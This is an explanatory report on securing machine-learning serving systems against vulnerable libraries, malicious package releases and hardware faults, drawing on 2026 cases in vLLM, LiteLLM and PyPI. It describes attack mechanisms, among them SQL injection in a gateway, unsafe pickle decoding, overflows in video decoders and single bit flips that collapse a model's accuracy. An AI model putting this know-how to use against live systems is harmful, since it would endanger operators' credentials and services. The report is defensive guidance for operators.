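# Securing machine-learning systems against vulnerable libraries and hardware faults

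## What a machine-learning system runs on, and how bugs and faults reach it

A deployed machine-learning system consists of a trained model and the software and hardware that run it. The model is a file of numbers, called *weights*. Other programs must load it, feed it inputs and carry out its arithmetic, mostly on graphics processors (GPUs). The system's operator gets most of this software and hardware from others, as libraries, drivers and chips, so securing the system largely means coping with flaws in parts that the operator did not make and, for hardware, cannot inspect.

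A system's *software supply chain* is all the code, files and build steps made by others that go into it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects that together cover an AI system from data collection to serving. The projects list 4,664 *dependencies*, the libraries a program needs. Those libraries need further libraries, called *transitive* dependencies, and the total comes to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. For every line in a project that somebody chose, dependencies add nearly four more. Few firms run all 48 projects, so a given deployment will be smaller, but the count also omits GPU drivers and the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components.

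### A server, a workstation and their layers

A hypothetical firm offers its customers an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone may download. The model runs on a server with eight data-centre GPUs, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. A gateway library, which is a Python package, sends each request either to this model or to an outside provider, so it holds the API keys for both. Two teams at the firm share a separate workstation, where they fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). Its graphics cards use GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstation cards. Strangers send data to the server all day. Only employees log in to the workstation, but both teams' programs run on the same cards.

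From the top down, this is what the firm depends on:

| Layer | Who makes it | What it can read or change |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | The lab that trained the model; a hub such as Hugging Face distributes it | Every output. Some file formats also carry code, which runs with the rights of the program that loads the file |
| Python packages | Firms and volunteers, through the public index PyPI | Whatever their process can reach: requests, files, API keys |
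| Native libraries | C and C++ projects such as OpenCV (images and video), often packed inside a Python package | The same, with direct access to the process's memory |
| Serving engine | An open-source project such as vLLM | All customers' prompts and answers, and the weights |
| GPU driver | The GPU's manufacturer | Part of it runs in the operating system's kernel, so potentially all memory on the machine |
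| GPU code | The manufacturer's libraries, the PyTorch framework, the engine's own contributors | Weights and intermediate results in GPU memory |
| Memory | Chip makers such as SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | Everything stored in it; a fault changes data that no program has written |
| Processor | Designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel | Every computed value |

The components in these rows are mostly not isolated from one another. On a typical server, the engine, its Python packages and its native libraries (*native code* is compiled machine code, usually from C or C++) run in one process and share its memory. A flaw in an image decoder therefore exposes whatever the engine has in memory at that moment. The gateway has the same problem on a smaller scale, since any package it imports can read the API keys.

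The firm also cannot review all this itself. vLLM is only one layer, and its *Release v0.28.0* contains 584 changes from 270 contributors, 76 of them new to the project. Many operators start from a prebuilt container image, which bundles Python packages, system libraries and GPU libraries, so updating the image replaces several layers at once. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a new GPU driver can alter a model's outputs because it carries out some floating-point operation differently. An unexplained change in outputs is therefore weak evidence of an attack unless the operator has recorded which driver was running.

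### Three causes and three results

Harm enters these layers by accident, by design or through the hardware.

The accidental kind is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can use. Publicly listed vulnerabilities get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. In October 2026 The Hacker News, in *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), reported a vulnerability in LMCache, a common add-on to vLLM. Anyone who could reach the add-on's server over the network could run code on the machine without logging in. The flaw only mattered where the operator had given that server an address other machines could reach, so network settings were the only defence until a fix existed.

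A *malicious release* is a version of a package that someone has deliberately put harmful code into. Early in 2026, attackers published a malicious release of LiteLLM, a gateway library of the kind the firm uses, and it sent users' cloud credentials to the attackers. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026), a supply-chain attacker can also tamper with model files, tokenizers (which cut text into the units a model reads), plug-ins and the descriptions of tools a model may call.

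Hardware faults may occur at random, in a worn or defective chip, or be caused deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Random faults are common enough to plan for. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) collects field figures of 0.07 errors per device per month for ordinary DDR4 memory in ByteDance's servers and 35 for an older generation of HBM in Huawei's accelerators. Newer HBM corrects many errors inside the chip. Even so, when Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, memory errors that the hardware could not correct interrupted the job 72 times, an average of once every 18 hours. At that rate, the firm's eight GPUs would have one such interruption in about four years. This estimate covers only errors that the hardware detected, so it excludes wrong results that a processor returns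 without reporting an error.

The distinction matters because the controls differ and partly conflict. Quick updating closes known vulnerabilities, but a firm that installs every new version within the hour will also be among the first to install a malicious one. Software updates also can't repair a faulty memory chip.

Bugs and faults can compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define these for language models as preventing disclosure of data and credentials, keeping the model's behaviour and outputs correct, and keeping the service up. The kind of bug or fault doesn't determine which of the three fails. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes an accidental software flaw through which requests from strangers could use up a vLLM server's memory, which stops the service but steals nothing. *GPUThor* (2026) recounts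 an earlier Rowhammer attack, GPUBreach, which flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, the records that map each program's addresses to physical memory. The attackers used this to take control of the whole system, including its secrets.

Operators notice a stopped service immediately. They may learn of stolen keys from a bill or from the provider. Wrong output is the hardest to catch because the server keeps responding, and its speed and error rates look normal on every dashboard.

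### Memory-safety bugs

A *memory-safety bug* is an error that lets a program read or write memory outside the object it should be accessing. To store an image, a program requests a block of memory of a certain size, called a *buffer*. If the program writes more bytes than the buffer can hold, Python would raise an error, but compiled C or C++ code normally does not check, so the extra bytes overwrite whatever is next to the buffer. That may be another customer's text, a number the model is about to use, or the address of the code the processor will run next. In the last case, an attacker who chose the extra bytes can take over the program's control flow, the order in which its instructions run.

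OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in the firm's own stack. When a customer sends vLLM a video, vLLM passes it to OpenCV, which includes its own copy of the video library FFmpeg. A decoder in that copy could write 9,600 bytes into a 2,400-byte buffer. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could combine this flaw with a second one to run code on the server, in every vLLM version from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1 fixed it. Servers without a video model were not affected. On the others, the flaw was three layers below anything the operator had knowingly installed, and a default vLLM installation doesn't require a login.

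Inference engines have such bugs in their own code too. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in llama.cpp, a widely used engine written in C and C++. The bug, dated 26 November 2026, could let a stranger on the network crash the server or run code on it.

### The first studies: wrong predictions from sound models

About a decade ago, researchers linked ordinary bugs to wrong predictions. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked the code around the model, mainly in OpenCV and in Malheur, a program that sorts reports on malicious software into families. Earlier work on fooling machine-learning systems had concentrated on the learning algorithm, for example on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a particular model misclassifies them.

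Their method adapts *fuzzing*, in which a tool repeatedly mutates an input and records which versions crash the program. A wrong prediction does not crash anything, so a fuzzer would miss it. Stevens and colleagues therefore suppressed the genuine crashes in OpenCV's face-detection sample and added a line that deliberately crashed the program whenever it found no face. Starting from a portrait, the fuzzer took 10.1 million mutations to produce a valid JPEG that Google Photos displayed as a clear face but OpenCV's decoder rendered incorrectly, so the detector found no face. The attack worked in all five trials. The model was sound, and the attackers did not alter it or need to know anything about it.

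Malheur fared worse in one respect, because a corrupted archive could overwrite the feature table in memory and so move other people's samples into the wrong family, which no adversarial example can do. This was more a demonstration than a usable attack, as the experimenters had switched off the operating system's randomisation of memory addresses.

Stevens and colleagues found seven bugs: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur, one in libarchive (which Malheur uses to unpack files) and one in scikit-learn and the NumPy package beneath it. Three received CVE numbers, all for bugs that allowed code execution or a crash. The bugs that only skewed results received none, and maintainers marked many of them as not worth fixing. Scanners that look for CVE numbers will therefore miss them. Filtering inputs also helps only partly. When Stevens and colleagues screened images with a second decoder, only 7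 of 3,197 crash-inducing files got through, but the images with undetectable faces passed because they were well-formed files.

In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) examined three deep-learning frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build and run neural networks. TensorFlow had over 887,000 lines of code and 97 Python dependencies, and Torch had 590,000 lines and 48 Lua modules. Caffe depended on 137 libraries, though it had only 127,000 lines. They obtained CVE numbers for 15 vulnerabilities, all in packages that the frameworks use. Eleven were in OpenCV.

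One of the bugs could make a NumPy function loop forever on an empty input, and a crafted sound file triggered this loop and hung a sample sound classifier. Another was in OpenCV's reader for BMP images, which set aside 256 × 4 bytes for the colour palette but took the number of colours from the file, where an attacker could write any number. Xiao and colleagues used the resulting overflow to gain remote control of a machine running one of Caffe's sample programs. They also argued that a memory bug could overwrite a classifier's answer or make the program skip the model. They did not demonstrate either attack, so the evidence that bugs can cause wrong predictions comes mainly from Stevens and colleagues.

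Both studies were small and predate today's language models. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed a larger set of 3,049 vulnerabilities across TensorFlow, Caffe, OpenCV, Keras and PyTorch. The pattern has held up fairly well. The vLLM video flaw of 2026 is another overflow in a media decoder, reached through OpenCV.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

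Hardware faults can corrupt a model's output even when the software has no bugs. One such fault is a *bit flip*, in which a stored 0 becomes 1, or the reverse, without the program writing it. Its effect depends almost entirely on which bit flips.

The 16-bit format float16 stores a number as one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that form an integer *e*, and ten fraction bits *f*. For ordinary values the number is

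(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × 1.*f*

The weight 0.5 is 2^−1, so *e* is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes *e* to 11110, or 30, which makes the weight 2^15, or 32,768.

Many models use bfloat16 instead, which also has 16 bits but gives eight to the exponent and seven to the fraction, and subtracts 127 in place of 15. There 0.5 has *e* = 126. The same flip makes it 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Other bits of the same weight behave quite differently:

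| Bit that flips in 0.5 | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Next exponent bit | 0.00195 | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50049 | 0.50391 |

The effect of a bit flip also depends on its direction. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number, making it larger, while flipping one from 1 to 0 shrinks the number towards zero, and the network usually still works. The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all trained weights, so flipping that bit in a trained weight almost always makes the weight larger.

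Experiments seem to disagree about how often a bit flip ruins a language model because they average over different things. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected one random flip per run into three float16 models of roughly four to nine billion weights, across 13 tasks. The average performance loss never exceeded about five percentage points. But when they fixed the position of the flip, on a reading-comprehension test with Microsoft's Phi model, a flip in the top exponent bit cut accuracy from 84% to 63%, while no other position took it below 80%. A loss of 21 points on one bit in 16, with no loss on the others, would average 1.3 points, which is what they had measured for random positions at the same stage of the computation. The agreement is partly luck, since results for the other bits varied by several points, but it shows how a small average can hide a large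 danger.

Ko and colleagues flipped only the top exponent bit of bfloat16 values in a Llama model with one billion weights. With an average of 1.5 flips per run, the model's performance fell to near guessing in 10 of 100 runs; with an average of 0.15, it did so in 1 of 100. Roughly one such flip in fifteen therefore caused this collapse. This probably understates the risk from flips in weights, because nearly all the flips hit *activations*, the intermediate results that the model computes and discards, which outnumbered the weights by about 156 to 1.

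An attacker who can choose which bit to flip does not face those odds. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that flipping one exponent bit in software reduced the accuracy of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B to 0% and turned its output into multilingual gibberish, although the part of the network that held the altered weight handled only about 4% of the text. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports inducing flips in hardware on an Nvidia A6000, a GDDR6 workstation card like the ones the firm's two teams share. A single flip in a float16 weight cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%.

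An operator can sometimes choose the number format. Huang and colleagues found that models recover best from bit flips when their weights are stored as quantised integers, followed by float16, 32-bit floating point and then bfloat16. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so flipping even its top bit changes a weight by no more than half the available range. Quantising the weights does lose some accuracy in normal operation.

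A wrong activation affects one request, but a flipped bit in a weight stays in GPU memory and distorts every customer's answers until someone reloads the model from disk. If the memory cell is defective, the error may return after the reload.

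## Listing the components and patching known vulnerabilities

Handling known vulnerabilities is routine work, and the routine is the same for a machine-learning system as for a web shop:

1. List every component with its exact version.
2. Compare the list with databases of known vulnerabilities.
3. Rank the matches, since there are usually too many to fix at once.
4. Install fixed versions, or block access to the flaw until a fix exists.
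5. Check that the fixed version is the one actually running.

In practice the list is nearly always incomplete, and some of the databases lag weeks behind the attackers.

### The bill of materials

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Each entry gives at least a name and a version, and often a supplier, a licence and a checksum. CycloneDX and SPDX are the most widely used formats, and both now cover machine-learning models. CycloneDX has had a component type for them since version 1.5, with a model card that can hold the architecture, the training datasets and test results. SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile and a dataset profile, with fields for a model's type, its training and its known limitations. The firm from the running example should record at least the model's exact revision on the hub, its tokenizer and the checksum of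 every weight file, because otherwise it can't say later which model it was running.

The quality of an SBOM depends heavily on which file the generating tool reads. Python developers often list the packages they want in requirements.txt, with a loose version range or none at all. A *lock file* records the exact version of every package the package manager selected, including transitive dependencies. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, tested two popular generators, Syft and Trivy, on 2,414 open-source repositories in four languages. Both tools produced accurate and consistent lists when given lock files. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between tools in earlier studies to the looser files those studies used as input.

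*Beyond Compliance* (2026) finds the same problem in the SBOMs that GitHub generates. Of 9,575 Python entries with no version, 62% came from requirements files that gave only the package name. Such an entry is nearly useless for security because a scanner can't use it to distinguish vLLM 0.14.0, which has the video flaw described above, from 0.14.1, which doesn't.

The firm should therefore start from a lock file, which package managers such as Poetry generate but a plain pip install does not. It should then scan the finished container image. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an image combines the packages of all its layers, and no single file declares them all.

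### What the list leaves out

Python packages with compiled parts usually come as *wheels*, which are pre-built archives. A wheel has to work on many versions of Linux, so a packaging tool called auditwheel copies the system libraries the wheel needs into the archive. Developers call this *vendoring*. The operating system's package manager has no record of these copies, and many scanners miss them. Pillow, a common image library, contains 16 of them. The security firm Socket reports that Syft and the scanner Grype detected none.

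*Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular packages on PyPI contain vendored libraries, but that through dependencies they affect 28% of PyPI. The vLLM video flaw involved such a library. A list of Python packages would have included OpenCV but not its bundled copy of FFmpeg, which OX Security identifies as version 5.1.

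Scanners that do notice vendored libraries often report vulnerabilities that have already been fixed. Linux distributions *backport* fixes, which means they add them to an old version of a library without changing its main version number. The latest OpenSSL package for Debian 9 still has the upstream version 1.1.0l but contains fixes for 25 later CVEs, so a scanner that reads only "1.1.0l" raises 25 false alarms. Alexopoulos and colleagues avoid this by identifying exactly where each copy came from. Packaging tools change a library file's header but not its machine code, so they compute a checksum of the code and look it up in a database of old Linux packages. If nothing matches, they assume the library was compiled from source and extract its version from the file, usually by calling a function in the library that returns it.

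In a test on 217 library files, this method correctly identified the origin of 216, and every vulnerability it reported was real. With four existing tools, at least two-thirds of the reports were wrong. The researchers then checked the 100,000 packages for only ten CVEs. They found 39 packages whose latest version still included a vulnerable copy, and 312 more whose code could reach the vulnerable function through a dependency.

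A simpler remedy is to include an SBOM in the wheel itself. Larson (2025) wrote the standard for this, PEP 770, which auditwheel now supports. In *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*, Larson counted over 300 PyPI projects that ship SBOM data this way. That is a small share of the 1,878 packages at issue, even if all of those projects are among them.

A component list covers only part of the GPU software. Nvidia's CUDA libraries often come as Python packages, so they are listed with a name and a version. The GPU driver is missing because the host machine loads it separately, so the operator has to add the driver and firmware versions by hand. GPU code compiled into PyTorch or vLLM usually has no entry of its own either; only the package that contains it is listed, with its version.

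Programs can also fetch or build code after they start, and lock files don't cover this code. Some models come with their own Python files, which the serving engine downloads with the weights, and some engines compile GPU code when they first need it. An easy test is to start the system with outbound network access turned off and see what stops working.

### ShadowMQ: a flaw that spread by copying

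An SBOM does not list source code that a developer copied from another project. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* (2025) describes how a dangerous coding pattern spread this way through much of the software used to serve machine-learning models.

Inference engines often split their work among several processes, which exchange messages through a library called ZeroMQ. In 2024 Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack decoded incoming messages with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Decoding a pickle can run code, and the connection required no login, so anyone who could reach the server over the network could take it over. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and SGLang, whose vulnerable file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

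Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format, in October 2024, but copies of the code in other projects remained vulnerable. Fixes for vLLM and TensorRT-LLM followed in May 2025, and Modular's came in June. When Oligo published its account that November, SGLang had only incomplete fixes, and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve had none.

Scanners look for published vulnerabilities, so they miss copies of vulnerable code that nobody has reported. The operator can search an engine's source code for the dangerous call and allow ZeroMQ traffic only from the machines that need it. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers.

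### Code and weights need different checks

Cesarano and Monperrus claim that the mechanisms that secure ordinary software "do not transfer to AI systems", which would undercut this whole routine. Their argument is about verification. Two people who compile the same source code under the same conditions can get identical files, so any difference reveals tampering. Training a model twice does not give identical weights, because GPUs schedule operations in varying order, which causes slight rounding differences that grow over millions of training steps. A checksum can therefore show that the firm has the file the lab published, but not how the lab produced it.

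This is right for weights, but according to the same paper, people can still compare, audit and checksum container images, scripts and configuration files, and the 392 million lines it counts are ordinary code. The evidence on actual vulnerabilities also favours ordinary practice. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, examined 854 machine-learning repositories. The dependencies behind the most severe flaws included TensorFlow, but also OpenSSL, Pillow, the Linux kernel and the text editor vim. Their remedies include plain software updates. The serving flaws discussed here are ordinary too: a badly built database query, an unsafe message decoder and an overflow in a video library. The firm can adopt established practice unchanged for its code, but should add further measures for its models.

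The firm also needs to record which parts belong together. A fine-tuning adapter, a small file of extra weights, works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on. A search index works only with the embedding model that produced its entries. Package managers do not check these pairings, and a mismatch produces worse answers without an error message. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lock file for the complete system. Until a standard tool exists, the firm can keep a plain text file that lists the model revision, adapter, tokenizer, prompt template, engine and driver it tested together. If a patch goes wrong, the firm can use that file to return to the tested versions.

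### From advisory to attack in 36 hours

Several public databases list vulnerabilities, and they add a new flaw on different days. The clearest example is CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway. The project's own developers introduced it by mistake, and it is unrelated to the malicious LiteLLM release mentioned earlier.

When a request arrives, the LiteLLM gateway looks up the caller's key in a database. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 pasted the key into the text of the database query instead of passing it separately. A caller could send a "key" that contained database commands (*SQL injection*) and read the database without logging in. That database holds the credentials for every model provider the gateway serves.

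The dates come from Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, written for the security firm Sysdig, from NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* and from OSV's *PYSEC-2026-391* (2026):

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April, 21:14 | LiteLLM publishes an advisory on its own project page; a fixed version is already out |
| 24 April, 16:17 | GitHub's global database lists the advisory, so common scanners can find it |
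| 26 April, 04:24 | Sysdig records the first attack |
| 8 May | NVD publishes its record, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as exploited |
| 11 May | CISA's deadline for US federal agencies to act |
| 29 June | The Python community's advisory database adds an entry |

The widely quoted figure of 36 hours is the time from the GitHub listing to the first recorded attack. The attack came a little over five days after LiteLLM published its own advisory, so someone who followed the project's announcements directly had more than three extra days to patch.

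The attacker went straight to the three tables with the most valuable secrets and quickly got their unusual names right. Clark infers that the attacker had read LiteLLM's public source code or had help from a language model. Sysdig saw no sign that anyone used stolen keys afterwards, but its sensors cover only part of the internet, so earlier or more successful attacks elsewhere are possible.

A scanner that relied on NVD alone would have raised no alert until 12 days after the first attack, and one that relied only on the Python database would have raised none for about two months. The vLLM video flaw had a similar delay. Its advisory is dated 2 February 2026, but the Python database didn't add an entry until 29 June, according to OSV.

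The firm should therefore use a scanner that draws on several databases and subscribe to the security advisories for its gateway and serving engine. Larson (2025), in *Phantom Dependencies*, recommends Grype and advises using pip-audit, a popular Python scanner, only for systems written purely in Python. He also suggests testing the scanner by changing one version number in the SBOM to a release with a known flaw, scanning again, and checking whether the scanner reports the flaw.

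### Ranking what the scan finds

Zhou and colleagues checked a set of scanner alarms by hand and found 92.0% of them false, mainly because the application never ran the vulnerable code. Tracing which functions each program calls let them discard 61.9% of the false alarms. If tracing discards no real alarms, 100 alarms would fall to about 43, of which 8 are real, so about four in five would still be false. Tracing is also difficult to automate fully, because vulnerability databases often don't list the function that contains the flaw.

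Suppliers can publish their own findings in a format called VEX, for instance that a product contains a vulnerable library but never uses the affected part. VEX only records the finding, so someone still has to do the analysis.

Four measures help to order what remains.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attacker needs a login and how much damage is possible. It does not estimate how likely an attack is. Scores also depend on the scorer and the CVSS version. The LiteLLM flaw gets 9.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. For the original Meta flaw behind ShadowMQ, The Hacker News (2025) gives two scores, 6.3 and 9.3. A rule to fix everything above 7 would cover that flaw only if the scanner used the higher score.

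The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe attacks on a flaw in the next 30 days. Thrunt's *BerriAI LiteLLM SQL Injection Vulnerability* lists a score of 57% for the LiteLLM flaw on 8 June 2026, and Bitsight's *CVE-2026-42208 Details* lists 87%. EPSS scores only published CVE records, so no one could have used it as a warning in April.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. Its deadlines for fixing them bind only US federal agencies, but anyone can read it. A listing is a strong reason to act at once, but in the first weeks after a flaw is disclosed, its absence from the catalogue is little evidence that attackers aren't using it.

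**Reachability** is whether an attacker can get to the vulnerable code in a particular deployment. Only the operator can fully assess this, and it can override the other three measures.

Suppose that in May 2026 the firm's scan finds LiteLLM 1.83.6 and vLLM 0.14.0. The firm's model accepts only text, and customers hold keys to the gateway. runZero's *Latest LiteLLM vulnerabilities* describes two more flaws in that LiteLLM version besides the SQL injection. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) and Bitsight's *CVE-2026-42203 Details* give their EPSS values. The vLLM flaw is the video bug again, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) rates 9.8 for severity. A sensible order is:

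| Order | Flaw | Who could use it at the firm | What they could do | Evidence on exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CVE-2026-42208, LiteLLM | Anyone who can reach the gateway | Read stored keys and credentials | On CISA's list; EPSS 87% |
| 2 | CVE-2026-42271, LiteLLM | Anyone with a gateway key | Run commands on the machine | EPSS 4.1%, rising fast |
| 3 | CVE-2026-42203, LiteLLM | Anyone with a gateway key | Run code inside the gateway | EPSS 0.4% |
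| 4 | CVE-2026-22778, vLLM | Nobody, as long as no video model runs | Run commands on the server | The advisory describes a complete attack |

The EPSS values date from different days, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. The first and last flaws both score 9.8 under CVSS 3.1, so ranking by severity alone could not have produced this order.

The low EPSS values in the middle rows are also less reassuring than they look, because those two flaws require a valid key, which the first flaw may let a stranger steal. LiteLLM 1.83.7 fixes all three flaws, so the firm needs only one urgent update. The vLLM update can wait for the next regular maintenance, as long as nobody loads a video model before then.

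### Installing fixes without breaking the service

Updating the gateway doesn't protect keys that were already stolen. Clark advises operators to replace every key stored in any LiteLLM gateway that was open to the internet while vulnerable, even if nothing suggests a break-in. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, recommend searching the database's query history for signs of the attack. Clark's advice is safer because a database may not have kept a complete history, and replacing keys is little trouble compared with dealing with a stolen provider account. If the firm can't update right away, it can block the attacker's route to the faulty query by turning off the gateway's error logging with a setting named in the advisory.

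AI systems now find many vulnerabilities, so operators have more fixes to install. Updates can also break the machines they are meant to protect. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

Ranking fixes matters more as their number grows, because treating every fix as an emergency means skipping tests on all of them. The firm could install a fix the same day if outsiders can reach the flaw or attackers are already using it, and collect the rest into a weekly update. Some firms wait several days before installing any new release, to protect against malicious ones. They need an exception for urgent fixes, or the 36 hours will pass while they wait.

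The firm should install each update on one server first, run a fixed set of prompts before and after, and compare the answers, speed and memory use. This matters particularly for serving engines, because their security fixes are usually released with other changes. An operator who moves to vLLM 0.28.0 for one fix gets all 584 changes in that release. If the firm keeps the previous container image, it can roll back within minutes, but doing so also restores the vulnerability.

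Sometimes another package blocks the update. *PyPitfall* (2025) analyses 378,573 Python packages and identifies 4,655 that explicitly require packages with known vulnerabilities. If the firm depends on one of these, it has to wait for the maintainer to update it, replace the package, or force the newer version and test carefully.

### Versions chosen by language models

Language models now write much of the code that determines which packages a system installs, and they sometimes choose the versions too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow, covering 267 libraries. In one set-up, the models were prompted to give a version number beside each import, and in another they wrote a requirements file along with the code. The researchers then looked up each version in OSV's vulnerability data as of February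 2026.

When prompted to give a version beside each import, the models did so for 27% to 95% of the libraries they used. In requirements files they gave versions for only 6% to 59%, which again leaves SBOM entries with no version. When versions were requested beside imports, 37% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model, involved at least one version with a known vulnerability. The models also tended to choose the same outdated releases. Three-quarters of the version notes for requests, a popular networking library, named 2.31.0. The median version a model chose was 9 to 31 months older than its training data.

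These rates probably overstate the models' part in the problem. The study included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and when a model's output gave no version, the researchers counted the newest release as the model's choice. The most common vulnerable entry was Django 6.0.1, with 400 occurrences, but when the output did specify a Django version, it was most often 4.2.0. Many of the 400 occurrences therefore appear to come from the researchers' default. The newest model in the study dates from March 2026, and later models may produce different results.

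The comparison of remedies is more useful because every model faced the same tasks and counting rules. Telling models to avoid vulnerable versions made almost no difference. The share of affected tasks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose by 4.3. Giving the models a list of safer versions, looked up beforehand, cut the share to between 11% and 28%. The code also installed and passed automatic checks much more often. A team that uses coding assistants should use a package manager and a scanner to choose versions, then have the assistant work with those versions.

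Wang and colleagues also found that for 95% of the vulnerable versions, no release in the same major series was free of known vulnerabilities. A clean version would require moving to a new major series, which often means changing the code. For many libraries, a realistic target is a version without any flaw that an attacker can reach, even if the scanner still reports a few matches.

### Checking that the fix is running

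A lock file lists the library versions that should be running, which may differ from the ones that are. A server that started before an update still has the old libraries in memory, and an old container image can bring back a flaw that the firm has already fixed in the source. After an update, the firm should restart every affected process, check the library versions inside each running container, and scan the deployed image again.

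When software comes from a vendor, the upstream version number may not show whether the vendor has added a fix, so customers have to check the vendor's advisory. Upstream vLLM had fixed the video flaw by early February 2026, but Red Hat was still adding fixes for its own AI products to the NVD record on 29 June.

The last check is for machines missing from the list. Clark warns that development teams often set up AI gateways without a security review, and these may hold live provider keys. Searching the internal network for these gateways, and comparing provider bills against known gateways, can reveal unpatched copies that scans would have missed.

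### Reporting duties in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notice. These duties also cover products that were already on the market.

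The Act's other main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. One of them requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM that covers at least their products' top-level dependencies.

A firm that offers a model only as an online service generally falls outside the Act. If it also sells an app that depends on the service, the Act can treat the firm's server software as part of that product, and an attack on the gateway may trigger the 24-hour deadline.

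## Keeping malicious package releases out

A vulnerability scanner can't flag a malicious release in its first hours because no database lists it yet. Protection therefore depends on which new versions the firm accepts and how soon it accepts them.

Most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. Developers create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The firm can avoid many of the malicious ones by spelling package names carefully. Harmful code in a new version of a package that the firm already uses is harder to avoid. Attackers put harmful code into new versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. LiteLLM is an attractive target because it holds keys and is widely used. Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* (2026) reports that it is present in 36% of cloud environments.

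Attackers had targeted machine-learning packages before. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package named torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's nightly builds for Linux needed a package of the same name from PyTorch's own index, but pip installed the PyPI version instead. For about five days, the malicious package copied SSH keys and other files from users' machines. In December 2024, attackers hijacked the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, and added a cryptocurrency miner. A few days later, they used a stolen publishing token to upload two more malicious versions. LiteLLM's attackers used the same two methods in reverse order.

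### March 2026: a stolen publishing token

Software projects usually test and publish their code through a *build pipeline*, a series of automated steps on a hosted service. LiteLLM's pipeline included Trivy, a security scanner. According to Wiz, a criminal group called TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy, and the pipeline ran the compromised version.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that made this attack so damaging. The pipeline fetched Trivy without specifying a version. All its steps shared one environment. That environment held long-lived tokens for publishing to PyPI and the container registries, so the scanner could read them.

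On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards, without needing to change the project's source code. In 1.82.7, the harmful code ran only when a program imported the gateway module. Version 1.82.8 added a file called litellm_init.pth, so installing the package was enough to expose the machine (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). Python reads .pth files whenever it starts and can execute code in them, so every Python program on the machine set off the malware, even programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

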